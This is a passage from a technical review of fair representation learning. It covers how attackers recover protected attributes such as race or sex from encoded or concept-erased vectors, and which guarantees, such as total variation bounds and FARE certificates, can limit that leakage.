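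Training the adversary alone for several epochs first, or resetting its weights at intervals, did not help. This is some evidence against the explanation, but the encoder can still change after either step.

Making the adversary bigger had erratic effects. For age, an adversary with 500 hidden units cut the attacker's accuracy to 54.3%, but one with 5,000 units raised it to 60.2%, which is higher than with no adversary. Tripling the strength of the gradient reversal also raised the attacker's accuracy for race, from 56.0% to 60.2%.

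Part of the leak probably came from rare words. Elazar and Goldberg trained ten attackers and compared the tweets that at least nine of them classified correctly with those on which they split evenly. Words that occurred only in the first set were significantly rarer in the training data. They hypothesize that such words appear too rarely during training for the adversary to have much influence on how the encoder represents them.

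### Attackers outside the training family

*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) describes two ways adversarial training can fail. The encoder and the adversary may not reach the best solution, because their joint optimisation problem is not convex. Even if they do, the adversary belongs to one family of classifiers, such as networks of a certain size, so classifiers from other families may still predict the protected attribute.

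To look for the first kind of failure, they built a two-dimensional example in which the encoder can hide S completely and still predict the task label Y. Group 0 has clusters around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and group 1 has clusters around (−3, −3) and (3, −3). Y is 1 when the two coordinates have the same sign. If the encoder flips the sign of both coordinates for everyone in group 1, the two groups' distributions coincide exactly, and the sign of the first coordinate predicts Y almost perfectly.

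Balunović and colleagues ran adversarial training on this example with 100 different random seeds. The results varied widely, and recovery of the protected attribute rarely fell to 50%. Hiding S does not reduce accuracy in this example, so the failures must come from the training procedure.

For the second kind of failure, they attacked three adversarially trained encoders on the Adult data, where S is sex. One encoder, LAFTR by Madras and colleagues, had been trained against networks with a single hidden layer of 8 units, while the new attacker had three layers of 200 units. A simple preprocessing step proposed by Gupta and colleagues was enough for the attack to succeed on the other two, MaxEnt-ARL and Adversarial Forgetting.

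According to a note on the datasets, the reported figures are balanced accuracy, so chance is 50%. The last column of the table gives the difference in approval rates between men and women that would result if a bank used the stronger attacker's predictions as its lending decisions.

| Encoder | Attackers from the training family (%) | Attackers from outside it (%) | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
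| MaxEnt-ARL | 50.00 | 85.18 | 70 points |
| LAFTR | 72.05 | 84.58 | 69 points |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 66.68 | 74.50 | 49 points |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | – | 59.56 | 19 points |

MaxEnt-ARL is the most striking case. It appeared perfect in the first test, and a small network that Sadeghi and colleagues trained on its representations of the same dataset had also failed to detect the protected attribute, yet it was the worst of the four in the second test. If chance is 50%, LAFTR and Adversarial Forgetting had not really passed even the first test.

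Preprocessing can help so much because it can make the information about S already in Z easier to use, even though it can't add any. For example, if an encoder shrinks the difference between the groups to the fifth decimal place of one coordinate, a neural network that trains by small gradient steps may never learn to use it. After rescaling, the same network could learn to use it right away.

Unlike the other three, the fourth encoder uses two invertible functions, one for each group, and trains them to make the resulting distributions overlap. If its developers know how the original data are distributed, they can calculate an upper limit on any attacker's accuracy. The attacker's accuracy of 59.56% was under that limit but still well above chance, so this encoder reduced the leak but didn't eliminate it. Its accuracy at predicting income was 84.4%, compared with about 86% for the other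 three.

### A search over many attackers

Even if an auditor tries a stronger attacker, another might do better still. In their ten-year review, Cerrato and colleagues therefore chose the attacker with automated machine learning (AutoML), which tries many ways of preparing the data, many types of classifier and many settings, and keeps the combination that works best. They released the procedure as a library called EvalFRL.

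It covers eight methods and six datasets: Adult, German credit, COMPAS, a bank's marketing records, and census data from Alaska and Hawaii. They chose the two states because AutoML predicted race from the raw columns there much better than linear models did, so a linear probe would be a poor test. For each method and dataset, the procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the people at random into a training set (two-thirds) and a test set, and do this 15 times.
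2. On each training set, try 100 combinations of settings for the encoder and keep the one that predicts Y best.
3. Retrain the encoder at 11 values of γ, from 0 to 1. Training minimises (1 − γ) times the error on Y plus γ times a fairness penalty.
4. Take the activations of the network's second-to-last layer as Z.
5. Run the AutoML search on the training people's vectors and score the winner on the test people.

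This makes 8 × 6 × 15 × 11 = 7,920 sets of representations. The study ran about 110,000 AutoML fits in total, or roughly 14 candidate classifiers per set, compared with one or two probes in most papers.

If the fairness penalty works, the search's AUROC should approach 0.5 and its accuracy should approach the majority-class rate as γ rises. Cerrato and colleagues show the results only in charts, but the methods divide clearly into two groups.

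| Method | How it produces Z | AutoML's score at high γ |
|---|---|---|
| BinaryMI | Random zeros and ones | Fell towards chance |
| DetBinaryMI | Values rounded to a few levels, no randomness | Fell towards chance |
| VFAE | Random draw from each person's distribution | Fell towards chance |
| ICVAE | Random draw from each person's distribution | Fell towards chance |
| DebiasClassifier | Ordinary network trained against an adversary | Stayed well above chance |
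| Deep Domain Confusion | Ordinary network with a maximum mean discrepancy penalty | Stayed well above chance |
| NVP | Two invertible networks, with one coordinate set to zero between them | Stayed well above chance |
| LFR | Prototype probabilities | Stayed well above chance |

Only the methods in the top half add noise or round their outputs. A theorem in the same paper, discussed in the next section, predicts this kind of difference. Intuitively, an ordinary network can keep very small differences between people in its continuous outputs, but noise obscures these differences and rounding removes them.

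Two comparisons within the table support this. VFAE and Deep Domain Confusion both penalise the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups, but the attackers' performance fell towards chance only on VFAE, which has random outputs. It also fell on DetBinaryMI, which is BinaryMI without the randomness, so rounding alone seems to be enough to cause the drop.

LFR's place in the bottom half depends on the software. Cerrato and colleagues read the original 2013 method as random and discrete, but the AIF360 implementation they used returned the same continuous numbers every time.

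Noise doesn't guarantee that a representation hides the protected attribute either. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues' random forest recovered race almost perfectly from their version of VFAE on COMPAS, so the same method can leak almost everything or very little depending on its setup. Low scores at the highest values of γ are also less impressive than they look, because at γ = 1 the training objective gives no weight to predicting Y, and an encoder can hide S by discarding everything.

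On COMPAS, DebiasClassifier's predictions at high γ treated the groups fairly equally, but the search could still recover race from its representations. Testing only the decisions would have missed this. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that when S and Y are correlated, a classifier that is bad at predicting Y will produce similar outcomes for the two groups. A buyer who trained a better classifier on the same representations might therefore get less equal outcomes.

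### Erasers built to stop nonlinear attackers

LEACE equalises the group means, which stops logistic regression from recovering the attribute, but nonlinear attackers can still recover it. Several erasers published in 2025 and 2026 try to make the groups' whole distributions match.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, present a concept erasure method called LEOPARD. It learns a projection, which deletes some directions of the vector space and leaves the others unchanged. Training chooses which directions to delete by minimising the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the groups, using a version of MMD that is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

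Saillenfest and Lemberger warn that the attribute may remain linearly recoverable after density matching, because training only brings the discrepancy between the distributions close to zero. If the distributions were identical, their means would be too, and a linear probe should also fail. To address this, they apply a form of LEACE before the density matching. A linear test is therefore still useful after a representation passes a nonlinear one.

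Obliviator, from Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, minimises a related quantity, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It builds on the covariance between Z and a binary S, which is π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀). HSIC replaces Z with a very large set of nonlinear functions of Z and takes the squared length of the resulting covariance. With S coded as 0 or 1, this gives

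HSIC = π²(1 − π)² · MMD²,

so for a binary attribute, both methods push the same discrepancy towards zero. They differ mainly in what they may do to the vectors. LEOPARD can only delete directions, while Obliviator passes the vectors through a series of neural networks and, after each one, picks out the features that are most useful for other tasks and uncorrelated with S.

Older kernel methods mapped the vectors through one fixed set of nonlinear functions, then linearly erased the attribute from the result. Akbari and colleagues point out that this protects only against attackers that are linear in the mapped space. An attacker who applies another nonlinear function can still recover the attribute.

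The tests of Obliviator used short biographies, with gender as the protected attribute, and two sets of tweets from the collection that Elazar and Goldberg had used for race. Each result is the highest accuracy that any of several nonlinear attackers reached. With the best of the older methods, attackers still scored 8 to 12 percentage points above the majority-class rate on representations from the language model BERT. When BERT had been further trained on the task labels, the gap was 12 to 14 points. Obliviator brought the accuracy close to the majority-class rate in every case.

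### Attacking the newest eraser

Erasing a protected attribute with Obliviator can also make other attributes much harder to predict. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, compared erasers on the biographies at settings where an attacker identified gender with about 56% accuracy. Before erasure, a classifier could predict profession with 80.5% accuracy. After erasure with Obliviator, this fell to about 56%, or 61% if Obliviator had used the profession labels.

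Their own method, published in October 2026, kept it at about 74%. An encoder compresses each vector to 512 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the original from those numbers and S. Because the decoder is given S, the encoder doesn't need to store it, as in the Variational Fair Autoencoder, and an HSIC penalty discourages it from doing so.

Simai and colleagues normally measure leakage with a five-layer neural network, the strongest attacker they found in a preliminary search. They then attacked their own output with three more classifiers. One was a four-layer neural network, and another was a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which can draw curved boundaries between the groups. The third was nearest neighbours, which gives each person the most common label among the most similar vectors in the training data. The table shows their accuracies in per cent.

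| Attacker | Biographies (gender) | Tweets, mention task (race) | Tweets, sentiment task (race) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-class rate | 53.7 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
| Four-layer neural network | 55.6 | 52.9 | 64.1 |
| Kernel support vector machine | 54.3 | 56.0 | 63.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8 | 57.3 | 62.4 |

On the mention tweets, the neural network was less than three points above chance, but nearest neighbours, a much older and simpler method, was more than seven points above. Because the groups in this data are equal in size, decisions based on the nearest-neighbour predictions would have rates that differ between the groups by about 15 percentage points. Simai and colleagues say their main conclusions do not depend on the type of probe. That is fair for the other two columns, but on the mention tweets, an audit using only the neural network would have missed more than half of the leak.

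The results for the biographies look better, although an accuracy of 56.8% is unlikely to be chance in a collection of almost 400,000. The sentiment results look best, with no attacker more than a point above the majority-class rate of 63.1%, but accuracy can miss leakage when the groups are this uneven. A value of Z could be 1.7 times as common in the smaller group as in the larger one, and the larger group would still be the best guess.

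A permutation test confirmed that some dependence on race remained in both sets of tweets. Simai and colleagues computed HSIC on held-out tweets and compared it with the values from 500 random shuffles of the race labels. They repeated this on 20 separate subsamples at each of three sizes. If Z were invariant to race, about one subsample in 20 would test positive at the 5% level.

| Tweets per subsample | Positive results, mention task | Positive results, sentiment task |
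|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

For the original BERT vectors, all 20 were positive at every size. The eraser had therefore weakened the dependence, cutting HSIC at least 67-fold, but had not removed it. An auditor with 1,000 tweets would not have detected the remaining dependence.

The comparison may also make the erasers look slightly better than they are. Simai and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and reported the seed with the best balance of usefulness and leakage, following Obliviator's evaluation. They also trained each neural-network attacker three times and kept its highest score, which partly offsets this.

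In the mention results, the best attacker in 2026 reached 57.3% on race, compared with 63.1% for Elazar and Goldberg's attacker in 2018. Accuracy on the mention task was also lower, at about 70% instead of 81.5%, so some of the apparent progress may come from discarding more information of every kind. The comparison is loose because the encoders and data splits differ.

In a separate experiment, Simai and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how the owner edited the vectors. The attacker tried to predict whether a prompt was toxic from internal states of the language model Qwen2.5-7B, with chance at 50%. After an edit that matches the means and covariances of the states for toxic and non-toxic prompts, a newly trained probe scored 71.3%. When the attacker first inverted the edit, a new probe scored 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for unedited states. Inverting a known function adds no information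 about the prompt, so the first probe scored lower only because the information was in a form it could not use well.

### Which methods held up

Every attacker in the studies described here scored close to chance on representations from Obliviator, BinaryMI, DetBinaryMI and ICVAE, though for the last three only at high values of γ. The AutoML search also scored close to chance on VFAE, but the random forest of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues scored well above it. With the method of Simai and colleagues, attacker accuracy nearly fell to chance on the biographies but not on the mention tweets. Every encoder that relied on an adversary leaked the attribute to at least one attacker.

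Surviving these attacks is much better evidence than a single probe at chance, but in most cases the method's developers also chose the attackers. The AutoML search is more independent, though some of its authors had also developed BinaryMI. It tried only 14 or so classifiers per representation, a small sample of what a motivated buyer could try. A buyer may also have more data. A bank with a million customers could exploit a dependence that takes 5,000 records to detect, even if every attacker in the original audit had failed.

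## Can any result show that a representation is invariant?

Showing that a representation is invariant, or close to it, requires a limit on the accuracy of every possible attacker, including those nobody has tried. That limit depends only on the total variation distance between the groups' representations.

### The best possible attacker

The total variation distance D is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability that Z falls in the same set of vectors:

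D = max over A of |P(Z ∈ A | S = 1) − P(Z ∈ A | S = 0)|.

It is 0 if Z is invariant and 1 if the two groups' vectors never overlap.

Now let A be the set of vectors for which an attacker predicts S = 1. The attacker's balanced accuracy is

½ [P(Z ∈ A | S = 1) + 1 − P(Z ∈ A | S = 0)] = ½ + ½ [P(Z ∈ A | S = 1) − P(Z ∈ A | S = 0)].

The difference in the last bracket is at most D, and it equals D for the best choice of A, so the best possible balanced accuracy is (1 + D)/2. The optimal attacker predicts the group in which the vector is more common. In the one-bit example, D is 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.20, so no attacker can exceed 0.60 balanced accuracy.

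A trained probe is rarely optimal, so its score gives only a lower bound on D. If its true balanced accuracy is 0.58, then D is at least 2 × 0.58 − 1 = 0.16. A claim of invariance needs an upper bound. A proof that D is at most 0.2, for example, would mean that no attacker can have a balanced accuracy above 0.60, however much data or computing power it uses. Failed probes can't provide an upper bound, however many there are, because each one shows only that D is at least about zero.

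### From attackers to decisions

Madras and colleagues proved that D also limits the demographic parity gap, the difference between the groups' approval rates. Their proof treats the bank's decision rule as an attacker. Suppose the rule approves a larger share of group 1 than of group 0, with a gap of Δ. Guessing "group 1" for everyone approved and "group 0" for everyone rejected gives a balanced accuracy of ½ + Δ/2. No attacker can exceed (1 + D)/2, so Δ is at most D. If the rule favours group 0, the same argument works with the guesses swapped.

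In reverse, a bank that used a probe with a balanced accuracy of 0.58 as its decision rule would have a gap of 0.16.

The table converts D into these limits. The last column gives the highest AUROC that a given D allows, ½ + D − D²/2, which can be well above the best balanced accuracy.

| D | Best balanced accuracy | Largest gap in approval rates | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.51 | 2 points | 0.52 |
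| 0.16 | 0.58 | 16 points | 0.65 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 20 points | 0.68 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 40 points | 0.82 |

D doesn't limit differences in error rates. Suppose Y is a coin toss in both groups, and Z equals Y in one group and 1 − Y in the other. Then D is 0, but a bank that approves everyone with Z = 1 is always right about one group and always wrong about the other. Madras and colleagues handle this by also giving the attacker Y, which amounts to measuring D separately among people with Y = 0 and people with Y = 1.

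*Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) proves that the gap must be small when the mutual information I(Z;S) is small, and Luo and colleagues build on that result. If the groups are equal in size, I(Z;S) has to be below 0.029 bits to guarantee that no attacker exceeds 0.60 accuracy, and below about 0.0003 bits to guarantee that none exceeds 0.51.

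### The 80% rule

The same argument gives the bound by Feldman and colleagues that connects balanced error to the 80% rule. If a bank approves a share β of the minority and fails the rule, it approves at least β/0.8 = 1.25β of the majority. The gap in approval rates is then at least β/4, so the balanced error is at most ½ − β/8.

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, show that this link holds in only one direction. A balanced error of 0.40 or less always implies a violation of the 80% rule. The converse fails when β is small, so a violation is possible even when D is tiny. Suppose 1% of group 1 have vectors that never occur in group 0, and the groups are otherwise alike. D is then 0.01, but a bank that approves just those people approves nobody from group 0.

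They also give a version that doesn't depend on β. It puts a weight of 5/9 on approving someone from the minority and 4/9 on rejecting someone from the majority. A decision rule satisfies the 80% rule exactly when

5/9 · P(approve | minority) + 4/9 · P(reject | majority) ≥ 4/9.

If a bank approves 1% of the minority and 2% of the majority, the left-hand side is 0.441, below the required 0.444, so the bank fails. An auditor who cares about ratios should therefore look for a rule that minimises this weighted error instead of the balanced error.

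### Why a sample alone is not enough

An auditor can't obtain an upper bound on D from a sample without knowing something about the encoder or the data. Suppose Z can take a trillion values, all equally common, and a secret random list assigns each value to one of the groups. Anyone with the list can predict S perfectly, so D is 1. An auditor who samples 1,000 people has about a one in two million chance of seeing any vector twice. If there are no repeats, each person's group looks like a coin toss, exactly as it would if D were 0. No probe, permutation test or other statistical method could use that sample to tell the two cases apart.

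A vector of fifty continuous numbers can take far more than a trillion values. Real encoders are unlikely to contain a secret list, but ruling one out requires an assumption about the encoder. The two methods below make different assumptions to get around this problem.

### Computing the optimal attacker

Fair Normalizing Flows, the encoder by Balunović and colleagues with a separate invertible function for each group, makes it possible to calculate how common each vector is in each group. Call the two functions f₀ and f₁. If pₛ(x) is the density of records in group s, the density of its vectors is

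pₛ(fₛ⁻¹(z)) · |det ∂fₛ⁻¹(z)/∂z|.

We undo the encoding, look up how common the resulting record is in the group, and correct for how much the function stretches or squeezes the space. This calculation is usually intractable with an ordinary network because many records can produce the same vector.

Once both densities are available, the optimal attacker needs no training because it only compares them. To estimate D, Balunović and colleagues apply this attacker to a sample of vectors from each group. By their formula, about 22,000 draws per group are enough for an upper bound on D that is 0.02 above the estimate, with 95% confidence. The draws can come from the density model, so they need not correspond to real people.

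When records can take only a limited number of values, sorting gives the best pair of functions. Suppose 50% of group 0 live in the north of a town, 30% in the centre and 20% in the south, while the shares for group 1 are 20%, 30% and 50%. Swapping "north" and "south" in the records of group 1 makes the distributions identical, so D falls from 0.3 to 0. The swap may hurt accuracy, because northerners in one group now share a vector with southerners in the other, and the two may repay their loans at different rates.

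On Adult, the calculated limit on any attacker's accuracy was 61.12%, and the attacker that was actually trained reached 59.56%. The corresponding limit on the gap in approval rates is 22 points, which is a useful guarantee but far from invariance. Lowering D can also reduce task accuracy, which fell from 85% to 69% on a dataset about crime in US communities when D was reduced from 1.00 to 0.23.

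The main weakness is that nobody knows the true densities of the original records. Balunović and colleagues estimated them, and proved that if each estimate is within ε/2 of the truth in total variation distance, the true D exceeds the calculated D by at most ε. If each estimate on Adult were off by 0.05, the limit on attackers would rise from 61% to 66%. They acknowledge that the error is often intractable to compute. As evidence that their estimates were good enough, they trained attackers on the representations and found that the limits held. But a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on D, so this check could miss a serious error in the densities.

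There is also a practical cost. The encoder has to know every new applicant's group in order to choose between f₀ and f₁.

### Restricting the encoder to a few values

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023), in *FARE*, avoid estimating the density of the records. They point out that guarantees for density estimates require restrictive assumptions, such as a limit on how quickly the density can change. Their encoder instead has only k possible outputs, so an auditor can count how many people from each group receive each one. The best balanced accuracy is then a sum over the outputs z₁ to zₖ:

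Σ P(Z = zᵢ) · max{ P(S = 0 | zᵢ) / 2P(S = 0), P(S = 1 | zᵢ) / 2P(S = 1) }.

The procedure gives an upper limit on this sum that holds with 95% confidence:

1. Train a decision tree to predict Y while keeping the groups mixed within each leaf. Everyone in a leaf gets the same vector.
2. Use the training people to put confidence limits on the sizes of the two groups.
3. Count the groups in each leaf on a separate validation set, and calculate an upper confidence limit on how well an attacker could do in that leaf.
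4. Average these limits over a test set, and add a margin for sampling error.
5. If the result is B, report 2B − 1 as the largest possible gap in approval rates.

Suppose the two groups are known to be equal in size, the tree has ten equally common leaves, and each leaf is a 55–45 mix in the validation data. The measured D is then 0.10. With 4,000 people in the validation data, the upper limit on the larger group's share of a leaf is about 0.62, so the certified gap is about 0.24. With 40,000 people, the certified gap falls to about 0.15. A tree with more leaves could predict Y better, but each leaf would contain fewer people, so the limit would be looser.

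The results on real data are similar. For one encoder on the Health dataset, the measured gap between age groups was 26.2 points and the certified limit was 39.1. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 other classifiers on the same vectors, half of them to make the gap as large as possible, and all stayed below the limit. Some of those trained for accuracy had a larger gap than the original classifier, so measuring only one classifier would have understated the gap. The certified limit was much looser on five new prediction tasks from this dataset, ranging from 12 to 57 points when the measured gap was at most 5.

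FARE's certificate assumes that future applicants come from the same population as the sample. Its 95% confidence applies to only one encoder, so a developer who certifies many and publishes only the lowest limit needs a higher confidence level for each. The certificate is still the strongest kind of evidence discussed so far, because it covers every classifier and makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution.

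Small groups make any such guarantee harder. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives a number of people sufficient to show that a learner's approval gap in the population is close to the gap in its data. This number is proportional to (1/p₀ + 1/p₁)², where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the population. It is almost eight times as large with a 10% minority as with equal groups.

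Adding noise to an encoder can serve the same purpose as limiting it to a short list of outputs. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) shows that an auditor can estimate D if the χ² information between X and Z is finite. This quantity measures how much the distribution of Z for a single record differs from the overall distribution. It is infinite for a continuous encoder without noise and equals k − 1 for a deterministic encoder with k outputs. If it is 1 in each group and the auditor has data on 10,000 people from each, the best method's expected error in estimating D is at most 0.04. This bound applies to the average error over possible samples, and Jovanović and colleagues object that such a bound gives no assurance about the particular sample an auditor has.

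### Do deterministic networks keep all the information?

The ten-year review by Cerrato and colleagues contains a theorem that would make invariance impossible for many common encoders. Each layer of their network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector and applies a function σ to every coordinate. They assume that σ is injective (different inputs always give different outputs), as tanh and the sigmoid are. They conclude that every layer then preserves all the information about S, so I(Z;S) = I(X;S).

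The proof requires each layer to be one-to-one, so that X can be recovered from Z. Layers are not one-to-one in general, because multiplying by W can merge different inputs before σ is applied. Cerrato and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that the property holds even when Z has fewer coordinates than X. For example, suppose a record consists of two independent coin tosses, x₁ and x₂, and S is x₂. If W keeps x₁ and drops x₂, then Z = tanh(x₁), and the information about S falls from 1 bit to 0. A layer can also remove all information about S without reducing the number of coordinates, as in the earlier LEACE example, where a linear map turned (A, A + T) into (A, A).

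The theorem does hold if W never maps two different possible records to the same representation. When records have finitely many possible values, almost every choice of W satisfies this condition, even if the layer has fewer outputs than inputs. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are both coin tosses, Z = x₁ + 0.001x₂ has four possible values, and its third decimal place reveals x₂ exactly. But if x₁ is instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best balanced accuracy for predicting x₂ from Z is only 0.5002, barely above the chance level of 0.5.

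Cerrato and colleagues list several exceptions themselves. The common ReLU function isn't injective, since it turns every negative number into zero. Computers also round numbers, so in 32-bit arithmetic the sigmoid of any number above about 17 is exactly 1. The theorem also doesn't cover random encoders or those with heavily rounded outputs. It doesn't cover Fair Normalizing Flows either, because that method's encoder takes S as an input and can give the same vector to different records from the two groups.

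They add that S may become harder for a classifier to predict from Z even if no information has been lost, because the network can move the groups closer together. Their AutoML results are good evidence that deterministic encoders with continuous outputs leak information about S in practice, but don't prove that such encoders must leak it.

### Information that a particular user can extract

A leak of S in the third decimal place matters only if someone can detect it. If the bureau knows that every bank uses logistic regression, it could reasonably argue that hiding S from logistic regression is enough.

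V-information makes this idea precise by measuring how much a given class of predictors, V, can learn about S. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* takes the definition from work by Xu and colleagues:

I_V(Z → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | Z).

H_V(S | Z) is the lowest average log loss that predictors in V can achieve using Z, and H_V(S) is the lowest they can achieve without Z. V-information equals mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, but it can be much smaller if V contains only logistic regressions. In the exclusive-or example, the mutual information is 1 bit but the V-information for logistic regression is 0.

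Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase when the vectors are processed. In the exclusive-or example, adding the product of the two coordinates as a third coordinate raises V-information from 0 to 1 bit, although the product contains nothing new.

*Deep Fair Learning* (2025) gives a guarantee of this restricted kind for a much richer class than logistic regression. It covers smooth functions of the representation whose norm, a measure of how sharply the output can vary, is at most M. Among people with the same Y, and with groups of equal size, the groups' average outputs can differ by at most 2M√DC, where DC is the distance covariance, a measure of dependence between the representation and S. The bound is proportional to M, so it loosens when functions that vary more sharply are allowed. For yes-or-no decisions the bound has an extra term, because a smooth function can only approximate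 a sudden jump from rejection to approval.

Jovanović and colleagues reject such restrictions for representations that a bureau gives to others, since it can't control which models the recipients train. Balunović and colleagues criticise an earlier guarantee that covered only attackers with smoothly varying outputs, because the optimal attacker's output is generally discontinuous. These objections are convincing if the bureau releases the vectors, but less so if it keeps them and runs approved models on the banks' behalf.

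### How a restricted guarantee fails downstream

Even if every user uses only models from the approved class, the guarantee may not cover what they do with the outputs. The Madras proof turns a bank's decision rule into an attacker, so a restricted guarantee applies only if that attacker also belongs to V.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* proves a bound for a single yes-or-no linear decision. If the groups are equal in size and no linear classifier predicts S with more than ½ + ε accuracy, any linear rule's approval rates for the two groups differ by at most 2ε. If the best linear accuracy is 52%, the gap is at most 4 percentage points. The condition has to concern accuracy, because a linear rule can still approve groups with equal means at different rates, as in the different-spread example.

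The guarantee can fail when there are more than two possible outputs, as in the earlier example of a bank that assigned one of three products. Each product's score was linear, but choosing the highest score is nonlinear.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* confirmed this on the biographies. After an eraser had removed gender from the BERT vectors, linear models predicted gender at most 2% above the majority-class rate. The researchers then trained a linear model whose output classes were chosen to reveal as much about gender as possible. With four to eight classes, a second linear model could recover gender almost perfectly from the first model's outputs. These classes were not professions, so the result shows what a hostile user could do, and an ordinary profession classifier might leak much less.

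Several yes-or-no decisions can have the same effect. In the exclusive-or example, suppose a bank offers a loan to everyone whose first coordinate is 1 and a credit card to everyone whose second coordinate is 1. The two groups have equal approval rates for each product, so an audit of either decision alone would find no gap. But everyone in group 1 gets exactly one of the two products, while everyone in group 0 gets both or neither.

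## What does a probe that beats chance show?

When a probe beats chance on new people, the representation Z depends on the protected attribute S, but we can't tell why from the score alone. Z may reveal S only because Z predicts the task label Y, which differs between the groups. The probe may also be using features of the records that any encoder would pass on, even an untrained one. A bank's decisions based on Z may not depend on the information about S.

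### What the task label gives away

Suppose 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 repay their loans. An encoder that kept only the information needed to predict repayment perfectly would still reveal something about S.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* calculates how much. Let r₁ and r₀ be the shares of the two groups with Y = 1, and use Y itself as the score. If we draw one person from each group, the member of group 1 has the higher score with probability r₁(1 − r₀), and the two tie with probability r₁r₀ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₀). Ties count half, so

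AUROC = r₁(1 − r₀) + ½ [r₁r₀ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₀)] = ½ + (r₁ − r₀)/2.

The label alone gives an AUROC of ½ + |b|/2, where b = r₁ − r₀. If b is negative, an attacker can get this by using 1 − Y as the score. The AUROC is 0.80 in the loan example and 0.60 on the Adult data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes.

No attacker can exceed this number if Z contains no information about S beyond what Y reveals. In that case, the distribution of any score computed from Z depends only on Y. Let A be the probability that a random person with Y = 1 outscores a random person with Y = 0, with ties counting half. Pairs with the same label split evenly, so the AUROC is ½ + b(A − ½), which is at most ½ + |b|/2 because A is between 0 and 1. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.85 in the loan example must therefore be using information about S that repayment doesn't explain.

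Balanced accuracy has the same ceiling. In the tweets Elazar and Goldberg used, both racial groups had the same mix of sentiment labels, so b was 0 and the ceiling was 0.5. Their attackers' success in predicting race therefore can't have come from those labels.

A score below the ceiling doesn't rule out a further leak, though. Suppose Z is a noisy copy of S that is right for 75% of people, whether or not they repay. Its AUROC is 0.75, below the ceiling of 0.80, but none of the leak comes from predicting repayment. If we compare only people who repaid, the AUROC is still 0.75.

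### Testing within each label

An auditor can separate the two sources by comparing only people with the same Y. The attacker receives both Z and Y, and the auditor computes the attacker's AUROC separately for people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0. Chance is 0.5 in each group. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* averages the two results, weighting each by the number of pairs it compares, and recommends also reporting them separately because the average can hide a leak in one group.

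When Y and S are strongly associated, pairs with the same label Y have little weight in an overall AUROC. In the loan example, they make up only 32% of pairs.

The November 2026 paper tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Y was whether the image showed a collapsed lung, and S was whether it showed a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so the label-only ceiling was 0.886. The researchers applied LEACE, which equalises the group means, to vectors from three encoders, two of them medical.

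On the main encoder, RAD-DINO, an attacker given only the erased vectors had an AUROC of 0.804. Comparing this with the ceiling would have shown no sign of a leak beyond the diagnosis. But an attacker also given the diagnosis scored 0.771 within labels (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797). The other two encoders had within-label scores of 0.671 and 0.648. Only 170 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, so the results for patients without a collapsed lung are much less certain than the rest.

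The second test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with four general-purpose vision models and 85 pairs of attributes. One attribute in each pair, such as smiling, served as Y, and the other, such as high cheekbones, stood in for S. The table shows the range across the four models of the average AUROC on new people after LEACE.

| Attacker | What it received | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
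| Logistic regression | Vector | 0.538–0.554 |
| Neural network | Vector | 0.863–0.903 |
| Better of the two, within labels | Vector and Y | 0.860–0.900 |

After LEACE, attackers kept 91.5% to 97.3% of the within-label advantage over chance that they had on the original vectors. Overall and within-label scores differed by about 0.003 on average, because most attribute pairs were weakly associated. For such pairs, an ordinary nonlinear probe gives nearly the same result as the within-label test. The choice between the two tests matters mainly when b is large, as it was for the X-rays.

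### Why Z can't hide S both overall and within labels

A data owner might want Z to hide S in the whole population and also among people with the same Y. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that when b is not zero, no representation can do both and still keep a linear signal about Y. This holds even if hiding S means only linear guardedness, which requires just equal group means.

To see why, take any linear score meant to predict Y. If Z linearly guards S within each label, the score has some average g₁ among people with Y = 1 and g₀ among people with Y = 0, and these averages are the same in both groups. A group in which a share r has Y = 1 then has an overall average of g₀ + r(g₁ − g₀). The two groups' averages differ by

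b(g₁ − g₀).

Overall guardedness requires this to be zero. Since b is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so the average score is the same for people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0. The same argument works for whole distributions, so if Z is independent of S both overall and within labels, it is also independent of Y.

On the X-rays, the conflict lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung from 0.907 on the original RAD-DINO vectors to 0.731 after LEACE. The researchers then built a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalises the group means within each label instead of overall. It raised this AUROC to 0.865 with almost the same within-label leakage (0.767, compared with 0.771 for LEACE). On CelebA, TC-LEACE improved results only for strongly associated pairs, and the planned test over all pairs was not significant after correction for multiple testing.

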